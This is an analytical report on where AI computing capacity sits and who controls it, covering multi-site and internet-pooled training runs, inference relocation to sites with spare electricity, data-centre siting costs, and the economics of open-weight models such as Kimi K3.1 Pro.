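Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus when they can get one. Crusoe, for example, says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt data centre in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts, the combined power of all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design.

Long links can fail, and running many sites makes it harder to schedule work and save progress. The company also has to deal with more local governments and find skilled builders in more places. Fibre is cheap, but getting permits to lay it across several states may take a lot of work.

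A large campus also leaves the company free to change its training methods. Any method that works over slow links will work inside one building, but the reverse isn't true. If researchers discover a better method that requires constant communication, a company with one campus can adopt it at once, while a company with 23 small sites may have to keep the old method or train a smaller model. This flexibility matters most if the company expects its methods to change during the decades a building lasts.

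Electricity supply, however, favours splitting training across several sites. Large grid connections involve long waits, and a multi-gigawatt contract is risky for the utility, which may struggle to find another buyer in the same place if the customer goes bankrupt. Power lines also limit how much electricity one site can receive, since even the highest-capacity American lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link sites of between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts for training runs above 10 gigawatts.

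That forecast depends on sites of several gigawatts remaining hard to find. If they become common, companies will have less reason to deal with the complications of training across distant sites, even if the links between them are cheap.

### Many sites, one owner

If one company built Epoch AI's 23 data centres and sized each in proportion to the spare power at its plant, the Herfindahl index by site would be 0.05. The index by owner would be 1, the same as if all the chips were on one campus. Each site would have a complete copy of the weights, but the company would still decide who could use the model and at what price.

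Spreading training across sites could even strengthen the company's position. The largest site in the design has 779 megawatts of spare power. Without long-distance training, a single run could use no more than that, and a rival with one site of the same size could match it. By linking all 23 sites, the company can use about 13 times as much power. The rival gains nothing from cheap links unless it can also pay for more sites and chips, which cost hundreds of times as much as the network.

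Local authorities and utilities lose some of their influence as well. A county that refuses a data centre can stop a run that depends on that location, but not one that can use 22 others. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, the run can continue even if a site loses power. National governments keep more of their influence if all the sites are in one country, as they are in Epoch AI's design. A run across continents would involve more than one government, and any of them might inspect or seize the chips on its territory, including the copy of the weights stored on them.

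Training across distant sites may also help smaller companies. A developer that can't rent 50,000 chips in one place might rent 10,000 from each of five suppliers. It would depend less on any one supplier, but it would still have to pay for all 50,000 chips.

According to TechInformed, Microsoft's Fairwater network supports OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and Copilot products. OpenAI can train on machines in several states without owning them, but Microsoft runs the network that connects them.

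## Volunteers and small firms training a model over the internet

The methods that let one company train across distant campuses might also let many owners pool their chips and train a model that none of them could afford alone. Several small firms, including Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis, have organised such training runs over the public internet.

A home internet connection is far too slow for training a large model with plain data parallelism. Epoch AI considers DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per weight, the gradient is about 21 trillion bits. Each machine has to send and receive that much for every update, which takes eight days. DeepSeek's run had about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could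 have only about 600 million weights.

### Compressing the updates

Developers can exchange updates less often, as DiLoCo does, or make each update smaller, and they can do both. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes. Sparsification alone would lose the many small changes, so each machine saves what it didn't send and adds it to its next update, a method called error feedback. For example, if a weight should rise by 0.2 in each of five rounds and the machine sends only changes of at least 1, it sends nothing for four rounds and 1.0 in the fifth.

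*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combined all of these methods. Each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each change sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400.

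### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's first large run, in late 2024, used simpler compression. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with 10 billion weights on one trillion tokens in 42 days. Thirty contributors in North America, Europe and Asia supplied the chips, and up to 14 servers with eight chips each ran at once.

Each server computed for about 38 minutes, enough for 100 steps, and then exchanged updates at 8 bits per weight. The exchange typically took under 2 minutes when all the servers were in the United States, and 6 to 8 minutes when some were overseas. With a 7-minute exchange, the servers were computing 84% of the time. If they had exchanged 32-bit updates after every step, they would have spent about 28 minutes exchanging updates for every 23 seconds of computing, and the run would have lasted about five years.

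INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from early 2023 trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and the larger LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 showed that the method worked, but it was well behind the best models of its time. The training run also handled gradual changes in the number of servers better than sudden ones. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

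### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest documented training run over the internet in 2026, measured by total computation. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1's.

Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join without approval. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. Since a stranger might submit useless or copied work, a program called a validator tested some of the updates. It measured the model's error before and after applying an update, and penalised participants whose updates reduced the error more on random data than on the data assigned to them. The validator accepted up to 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates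 each round and 16.9 were used, so nearly a third went unused.

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, and every participant downloaded all the accepted ones. With 20 participants, downloading them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbps, which is faster than an ordinary home connection. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 Mbps per node, which fits the timing only if the limit applied separately to each of the eight chips. The downloads also grow with the number of accepted updates, so a much larger pool of participants would need another way to combine updates.

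Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The comparison is little help in judging how much training over the internet reduces performance, because the two models were trained on different data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. According to the Import AI newsletter (*ImportAI 449*, 2026), people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

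### Splitting the model between machines

In both runs, every participant needed enough memory to hold the whole model. Cruz objects in *Orion-100B* that this excludes almost everyone, since renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only a few of the model's layers.

The machines then have to exchange partial results constantly, but this slows training less for larger models. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the data exchanged and quadruples the computing, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Developers also compress the partial results. Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world.

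Orion-100B, a 2026 test by the firm Macrocosmos, had more weights than Covenant-72B. It split its 100 billion weights into 16 stages and ran three copies of each stage, using 48 separate chips in five American data centres. Compression reduced each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2 megabytes. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place.

One of these older chips rents for $1.25 an hour, so the 16 needed for a full copy of the model cost $20 an hour. This makes joining much cheaper but doesn't make training cheaper, because by the two projects' own figures, a dollar bought about the same amount of computation in each. Macrocosmos chose and rented all the chips itself, and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B trained on. Cruz leaves tests with unreliable machines, untrusted participants and home computers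 for later.

### Volunteers who only generate attempts

Reinforcement learning suits volunteers better, because machines can attempt problems without communicating with each other. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect divided the work:

1. A central cluster sends the current weights to the volunteers' machines.
2. The machines make 16 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, and score them automatically.
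3. Trusted computers check that the volunteers used the right model and didn't choose easy problems.
4. The central cluster uses the checked attempts to update the weights, then sends them out again.

Sending the 62-gigabyte file to everyone took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the volunteers kept working with weights that were at least two updates old. In an earlier test on a small model, a delay of up to four updates did no visible harm.

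The volunteers did about four times as much computing as the central cluster, partly because the system discarded problems on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed. Those problems didn't show which attempts were better. Harder problems produce more failures, so the volunteers' share could grow.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the finished reasoning model from Alibaba that it started from. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning, so there was less left to gain. Alibaba had also paid for the pre-training, the part that volunteers find hardest to divide among themselves.

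### Gathering enough chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. However, the computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

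Growth in 2026 looks much slower. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. It used eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, and at that rate, just under fivefold a year, internet runs would never catch up.

A single donor can already supply more computing than volunteers and small firms have pooled over the internet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an openly documented run on computing donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Lori Huang. The table compares the run's planned size with that of the internet runs, counting only the weights active for each token.

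| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Rented by one firm |
| Marin (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | One foundation |

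Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will stop the pools from growing. If the INTELLECT-1 training run had sent only a quarter of the changes to the model's weights, and used 4 bits for each instead of 8, it could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the larger run would have used 64 times as much computation.

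Adding participants reduces efficiency. In experiments with DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces efficiency by the same factor, a pool of 10,000 would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and in Google DeepMind's more recent tests with eight groups of chips, efficiency barely fell. A pool could also compensate by training for longer or recruiting more chips.

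Epoch AI considers recruiting the chips the main obstacle. Enough chips exist, since the largest data centres each hold less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, but most already have paying uses. At the speed of the average Covenant participant, matching one frontier data centre would take about 75,000 participants with eight B200s each, even with no loss of efficiency.

Jaghouar and colleagues are more hopeful in their account of INTELLECT-1. They argue that the rising cost of frontier models is concentrating AI in a few companies and governments, and that open developers can compete only by pooling chips. They point to Bitcoin as a precedent. Its network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. They think a pool with the right incentives could grow larger than any centralised facility.

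Epoch AI estimates that pools of computers training a model over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. It bases the estimate on two existing networks. The optimistic case is Bitcoin, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt-scale AI site that could train a frontier model. The more cautious case is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

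The Bitcoin comparison is weak on incentives, because Bitcoin miners earn a coin they can sell, while a pool that gives its model away has no obvious income to pay for chips. Bittensor pays in its own cryptocurrency, so its budget depends on what investors will pay for that currency.

Covenant-72B also didn't need pooled chips. At $50 an hour for eight chips, the accepted work cost about $1.6 million, and one start-up could have spent that on renting a cluster instead. Prime Intellect used a single cluster for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports again starting from a model pre-trained by another company, this one with 106 billion weights, and using up to 512 chips to improve it.

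### Who controls a pooled model

If 20 participants contribute equally, the Herfindahl index by chip owner is 0.05, but one organisation can still make the decisions about the model. Covenant AI chose its model's data and design, and changed the training settings during the run. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect controlled the cluster that updated the weights, the servers that distributed them and the program that assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this central coordination requires trust, and plan to replace it.

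Control over payment can also be concentrated. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an account of an earlier run on the system behind Covenant-72B, explains that validators stake tokens and assign the rewards. The validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, also keeps the saved copies of the model that participants need if they join late.

A dispute in April 2026 raised questions about who controls Bittensor. Covenant AI left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off Covenant AI's rewards and controlling the three-person group that approves changes to the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves replied that he couldn't suspend rewards and had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder may, though he acknowledged that such sales affect rewards. He didn't answer the claim that he controlled the group,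 according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

Steeves then restarted the project under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, on a site for Bittensor enthusiasts, quotes him as aiming for a trillion weights, but the model that followed in August had 8.6 billion. Participants worked on it separately. Each downloaded the current best version, improved it on their own machines and submitted the result, which replaced the old version if it made clearly smaller errors. There were 203 replacements in 70 days. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* gives the model's MMLU score as 75.3%, higher than Covenant-72B's, but doesn't identify the training data or establish whether it included test questions.

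This relay needs very little communication, but each improvement has to fit on one participant's chips, so the relay doesn't combine everyone's chips into a larger machine. Participants can leave more easily because each has a complete copy of the model. The same was true of Covenant-72B, whose developers also published the weights. In a split model like Orion-100B, each machine holds only about a sixteenth of the layers, so a participant who falls out with the organiser can't continue the work alone.

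## Running models where electricity is available

Running a finished model takes far less communication than training one, so the chips that answer a request can be far from the person who sent it. A company that runs out of electricity in one place can bring in more, or put its chips where there is spare power and send the requests there. Whether the second option spreads AI capacity or gathers it in new centres depends on which work can be done remotely and how many places have electricity available.

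### The energy to send a reply and to generate one

Suppose a question and its answer come to 5 kilobytes of text, or five millionths of a gigabyte. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for sending data, so sending them takes about 0.0003 watt-hours.

Generating the answer takes over a thousand times as much energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use and adjusts them to cover the same equipment. Its central value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. An answer from a model that reasons at length before responding takes about 4.7 watt-hours. A task given to a coding agent takes about 150, though that figure comes from one analyst's records of their own use.

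Even 0.34 watt-hours is probably too low for an average. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities. The most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the electricity, and many questions set off further requests that the user never saw. Multiplying the energy figure for a typical query by the number of questions underestimated total electricity use by a factor of 3.4.

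Sending electricity to the chips loses more energy than sending text to the user takes. If the power comes from 1,000 km away, a direct-current line loses about 3% of it, or 0.01 watt-hours per answer, which is over 30 times the energy needed to send the text. A million answers take 0.34 megawatt-hours, which costs $1 to $3.40 to transmit that distance on a well-used line. The same answers are 5 gigabytes of text, which Microsoft Azure's list price puts at 44 cents to send out, even to a customer nearby.

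The European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimates that telecoms networks in the EU used 25 to 30 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, about half as much as data centres, but text is a tiny part of what these networks carry. The energy used to generate one short answer could send 5.7 megabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the prompt and answer together.

Moving to where there is power helps only if power is what limits output. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring inference by its energy use, has a formula for this:

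tokens per second = min(K/c, P/e) × U

K is the chips' computing speed, c is the computation each token needs, P is the power that reaches the equipment, e is the energy per token, and U is the fraction of capacity in use. Suppose a fully used site has 80 megawatts and enough chips for 40 million tokens per second. At 3.5 joules per token, the power is enough for only 23 million, so electricity is the limit. In tests the paper cites, storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the energy to about 1.2 joules per token. The power would then be enough for 67 million tokens per second, so chips would be the limit and the company would gain more from adding them than from a site with more electricity.

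### Delay over several exchanges

Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, give a formula for the time a request takes when a server near the user passes it to chips somewhere else:

total time = client delay + m × network delay + queueing + computing time

The client delay is the time between the user and the nearby server. The network delay is the time for one exchange between that server and the distant chips, and m is the number of exchanges. Suppose the client delay is 20 milliseconds, queueing takes 100 milliseconds and computing takes 5 seconds.

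| Exchanges in sequence | Chips nearby (10 ms per exchange) | Chips far away (150 ms per exchange) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 seconds | 5.27 seconds |
| 20 | 5.32 seconds | 8.12 seconds |

The user would hardly notice the distance if a request needed one exchange, but with twenty exchanges the network takes 3 seconds and the request takes about 50% longer than it would nearby. The same 3 seconds would add only 0.5% to an agent's task that needs ten minutes of computing. A company can also reduce the number of long-distance exchanges by moving the agent's tools and data to the distant site along with the model.

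### What ties work to a place

A conversation with a model is hard to move to another site once it has started, because the chips save intermediate results for everything the model has read and reuse them at the next turn. To move the conversation, the operator has to send those results along or have the model read everything again. Bahi quotes an analyst's estimate of 39 watt-hours to reuse a million saved tokens and 390 to read a million new ones. At those rates, the next turn of a 100,000-token conversation would use 3.9 watt-hours at the old site and 39 at a new site that had to reread it. If electricity at the new site cost half as much, the move would break even on the ninth turn, counting only the energy for reading. These estimates are rough, because no provider publishes how much energy reusing saved results takes. A company can avoid the problem by choosing the distant site before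 the conversation starts.

Transfer charges matter when the input is large. At Microsoft Azure's list price, sending a 10-megabyte scanned document from North America to another continent costs a twentieth of a cent. Answering a question about a long document uses about 2.9 watt-hours, so electricity that is $50 per megawatt-hour cheaper saves less than a third of the transfer charge. For a 5-kilobyte chat, the saving is about 70 times the transfer charge.

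Laws often require banks, hospitals and governments to keep data in one country, which rules out sites elsewhere, however cheap their electricity is.

The table sorts five kinds of work by how far they can move. The figures for delay and exchanges come from Luo and Yang, except those for robots. The last column is an inference from these figures and the speed of signals in fibre.

| Work | Tolerable delay | Exchanges | How far it can move |
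|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a robot | Tens of milliseconds or less | Continuous | Up to about 1,000 km if it needs an instruction every 10 milliseconds |
| Voice | 100–300 milliseconds | 1–2 | Usually within a continent |
| Text chat | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 1–3 | To another continent |
| Background agents | 5–60 seconds | 3–10 | Almost anywhere, if their data can move too |
| Batch jobs, such as summarising an archive | Minutes to hours | Varies | Anywhere with power, chips and legal permission |

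For chat, the delay makes sense only as the wait for the first words, since a long reply takes about ten seconds to finish.

Luo and Yang also simulated ten data-centre locations, from Virginia to Singapore, using Azure's network delays and transfer prices. Almost all of the most urgent work and 78% of ordinary online requests stayed near their users, while 69% of background work and 79% of batch work went to sites chosen mainly for their electricity. This split arises partly because the researchers set the tolerable delays themselves and gave extra delay as much weight as electricity cost, even when a request would still arrive in time. Epoch AI's comparison of a 100-millisecond journey with a ten-second reply suggests that much more chat could be handled far from users.

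The simulated savings were small. The operator moved 38% of electricity demand and cut its electricity bill by about 10%. Sending work wherever power was cheapest moved 51% of demand but saved only 11%. A company therefore has little reason to move unless it can't get enough power at home.

Inference near users can run into power limits too, though each site needs less power. Connected Nation, a broadband non-profit, expects companies to put more chips in regional facilities near users. According to its figures, racks full of AI chips often draw 20 to 40 kilowatts, while traditional equipment in such facilities draws 5 to 8. Many existing buildings would therefore need new electrical and cooling systems, which is evidence against Connected Nation's view that electricity rarely limits inference.

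### A search across 4,000 regions

Luo and Yang take the data centres as given, whereas Qu and colleagues look for the best places to build new ones. They divided the world into more than 4,000 regions and estimated construction costs in each from its electricity, water, fibre and land. They then used an optimisation program to choose sites for the growth in capacity that the International Energy Agency projects by 2030, minimising total cost plus a penalty for any capacity left without power. They ran the program for 36 combinations of data-centre growth and climate policy.

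When each country relied on expanding its own energy supply, 10 to 15% of the world's data-centre capacity was still waiting for a connection in 2030. When data centres could be built elsewhere and receive work through fibre, over 95% of this delayed capacity got power. Construction costs were 44 to 47% lower, falling from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt of computing equipment in the scenario with the slowest growth.

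The percentage is so large partly because it leaves out servers and chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites estimates that computing equipment makes up 70 to 80% of the cost of an AI data centre. If $9.60 per watt is the other 20 to 30%, the equipment costs about $22 to $38 per watt, and the saving is 14 to 20% of the full cost.

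Qu and colleagues calculate the saving of $8.10 per watt relative to data centres that stay where they are and build their own power supply, which in their model requires expensive land and equipment. Many developers would use gas turbines. In the Carnegie model, doubling the cost of turbines for a 100-megawatt site reduces its value by $168 million, or about $1.70 per watt. The two models measure costs differently, but this suggests that a developer with access to turbines and gas would save much less by moving.

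In the slow-growth scenario, 45% of the relocated capacity comes from the United States, 14% from Britain and 9% from France. Canada, which has hydropower, cheap land and a cold climate, receives 47%. Norway receives 18%, Sweden 5% and Finland 4%. With faster growth, good sites in Canada and the Nordic countries run short, Canada's share falls to 29%, and the Arabian Peninsula takes more of Europe's work.

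The relocated capacity is about as concentrated by country after the move as before. The three largest origins alone give a Herfindahl index of 0.23, and the four named destinations give 0.25. But the United States has so much of the world's capacity that moving some of it to Canada reduces overall concentration. If a tenth of world capacity moved in these proportions, the American share would fall by about 4.5 percentage points and Canada's would rise by 4.7.

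### Flexibility, cables and political risk

Qu and colleagues assume that 25% of the work on AI servers and 10% of other work can run at any distance, while 5% of all work stays near its users. The rest can move if one round trip, including 5 milliseconds of processing, takes no more than 100 milliseconds. With fibre routes 20% longer than a straight line, that allows about 7,900 km. A limit of 50 milliseconds allows 3,750 km, which would put Abu Dhabi out of London's reach but leave most of Canada within reach of American cities. The stricter limit raised the share of capacity still waiting for power by only about 3%, so the main result doesn't depend much on this assumption. Counting a single round trip suits chat better than agents. An agent that made twenty round trips in a row could wait two seconds in total, even if each one met the 100-millisecond limit.

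They are more optimistic about cables and put no limit on fibre capacity, because companies use only about half of what existing undersea cables could carry. A separate check found possible bottlenecks on a few routes, including one in the Caribbean. Sending data causes 11% of the emissions from the relocated capacity, which implies much heavier traffic than in the chat example, presumably because data centres also handle video and stored files.

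The study is weakest on political risk. Qu and colleagues exclude regions where investors might not recover their money, but they don't model a government that cuts off power, seizes equipment or blocks data. They acknowledge that the full benefit depends on countries removing barriers to data transfers and to foreign data centres.

The program also chooses sites for a single year and includes no schedule for permits, construction or chip deliveries. The 95% figure is therefore better evidence that enough power exists somewhere than that companies could use it by 2030.

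### The cost of a year's delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues took time into account when they estimated the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. They based the estimates on its expected costs and revenue over 12 years and what it would be worth afterwards. Their estimate for the United States is about $10 billion, and the table shows how much various changes would reduce it.

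| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers pay 60% | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A company should be willing to pay double for electricity if that lets it open a site a year sooner. Electricity costs under 5% of the site's annual revenue in the model, while a year's delay costs about three months of full revenue. The delay doesn't cost a whole year's revenue because the company mostly receives the money later instead of losing it.

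The researchers also estimated how long projects take in each country. They counted from project approval, once the developer has its main permits and a plan for power, so their figures leave out the early part of time to power. The last column gives the wait for a grid connection, mostly using figures from the International Energy Agency.

| Country | Approval to first operation | Wait for a grid connection |
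|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | Not given |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| Britain | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | Not given |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |

Many developers generate their own power at first, so their projects can open before the grid is ready. A company can also pipe gas to turbines at the same site as the chips, which can save a year or more. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of turbines. This route is getting slower because large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, has sold out through 2028.

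The Emirates ranked first of the ten countries, with a data centre there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute this largely to speed, but by their own figures a three-month delay costs $178 million, so the Emirates' two-month advantage is worth about $120 million, or 1.2% of the American site's value. Other factors must account for most of the lead. Speed explains more of Germany's last place, because projects there take 18 months longer than in the United States.

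The ranking is also sensitive to demand. The model assumes that customers keep paying high prices for chips. An extra 5% of revenue would raise a site's value by 8.5%, more than twice the benefit of moving to the Emirates.

The consulting firm McKinsey compared the lifetime cost of building and running a 100-megawatt AI data centre in five places, excluding chips and servers. The cost per megawatt-hour of electricity used ranges from about $200 in eastern China to nearly $380 in London, and more expensive electricity accounts for almost 60% of the difference. This is compatible with the Carnegie model because the difference is small once chips and the revenue they earn are included. At full load for a year, it comes to about $158 million, roughly 7% of the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect from a site of that size.

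McKinsey also found that a cheap site doesn't guarantee a high return, because rents depend more on the type of customer than on the location. London, Singapore and Northern Virginia attract investment despite high costs or long waits for power, because they have dense fibre networks and many customers.

The Carnegie ranking overlaps with the destinations that Qu and colleagues found. Finland and Canada are in its top four, behind the Emirates and the United States. The two models differ most on the United States, which is the largest source of relocated capacity in Qu and colleagues' model and among the best places to build in Carnegie's. The main reason is probably that Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who produced the Carnegie ranking, assume a favourable American location such as Texas and allow for temporary gas turbines.

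### Projects in Texas, the Gulf and the Nordic countries

So far, American construction fits the Carnegie model better. Developers who couldn't get enough power in Virginia have often gone to other states, such as Texas, rather than abroad. At Stargate Abilene, the first 147 megawatts were running after 13 months, with some of the early power coming from gas turbines. By December 2025 the site had about 100,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

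China's government is pushing a similar shift within its own borders through a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which directs new capacity away from the crowded coast to western regions with more energy. Requests can travel a long way within China without crossing a border. Most of the data-centre demand that Singapore can't accommodate crosses a border but goes only as far as neighbouring Johor in Malaysia.

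The Gulf has begun to attract the very large projects that both models predict. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Such a site needs American permission to import its chips.

The war between the United States and Iran then exposed a risk that neither model's main results include. Iran's military threatened Stargate UAE, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a short war that delays projects by six months would end the Emirates' lead, making a data centre there worth 1.7% less than an American one. The gap would grow to 7.8% with a long war and a one-year delay, and the Emirates would fall to sixth place.

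The Nordic countries have the electricity and the cool climate but, so far, much less data-centre capacity. McKinsey puts Sweden's large commercial data centres at 0.8 gigawatts in 2025, compared with 2.2 in Britain and 36 in the United States. In July 2025 the British company Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced a jointly owned AI site near Narvik, in northern Norway. It would start with 230 megawatts and run on hydropower, with OpenAI as the first planned customer. All of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

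The sites in Abilene (Crusoe), Abu Dhabi (G42) and Narvik (Nscale and Aker jointly) have different developers, but OpenAI was a planned user of all three. If the sites were the same size and OpenAI used all of their capacity, the Herfindahl index would be 0.33 by country and by developer but 1 by user. All three belong to OpenAI's Stargate programme, so they aren't a fair sample of the industry, but they show how one company's computing can spread across countries without changing who controls its models.

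A host country still gains some influence, because its government can tax and inspect the site, require a local partner and, in a crisis, shut the site down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's capacity would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that capacity off. But hosting chips doesn't give the country the weights of the models that run on them, and a local copy soon becomes outdated unless the developer keeps supplying new versions.

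## Models whose weights anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to decide who may run the model, modify it or sell access to it. Copying the best open-weight models takes minutes, but renting the machines to run one costs more than half a million dollars a year. Only a few companies publish the weights of models near the frontier. Publishing weights therefore increases the number of companies that can supply a model more than the number that can make one.

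### The cost of copying and running Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. In this mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are divided into separate groups, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different groups.

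According to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The two are the same size, so K3.1 Pro should need about as much storage as K3 and similar hardware. The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's files at 1,561 gigabytes. The table compares the cost of moving that much data with the cost of renting machines to run the model.

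| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Download at 10 Gbps | 1,561 GB × 8 ÷ 10 | 21 minutes |
| Download at 100 Mbps | 1,561 GB × 8 ÷ 0.1 | 35 hours |
| Sending the file out at Microsoft Azure's list price | 1,461 GB × $0.087, after 100 GB free | $127 |
| Eight NVIDIA B300 chips for a year | $72 × 8,760 hours | $631,000 |
| 32 older H100 chips for a year | $64 × 8,760 hours | $561,000 |

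Sending the model to another company costs less than two hours' rent on either the B300s or the H100s. The B300 rent comes from Runpod's *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod*, and Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for the H100s.

Memory largely determines how many chips the model needs. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them would hold 1,280 gigabytes, too little for the file. *Kimi K3*, the official guide to running the model with the widely used program vLLM, recommends at least eight of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips, and several machines for real customer traffic. Using a single machine may also limit how much text the model can take into account at once. Runpod's eight B300s have room for about 128,000 tokens of context, although K3 can handle a million.

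The rent is the same whether the machine serves one person or hundreds. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting only output tokens, a $72-an-hour machine has to generate 7.2 million an hour, or 2,000 a second, to match that price. One user can't keep it that busy. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports a top speed of 842 tokens per second for a single request, on 16 GB300s. If those chips rent for as much as B300s, a million tokens cost about $48, even if the user never pauses.

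Sharing a chip among users is cheaper because a chip answering one request spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and it can use each read to serve many requests at once. Large hosts also have customers who are busy at different times, as Insull's power stations did, so their chips sit idle less.

### Why most frontier weights stay put

Copying a closed frontier model would cost about as little as copying Kimi. Its owner prevents copying for commercial and security reasons, and that obstacle is the same for a nearby rival as for one on another continent.

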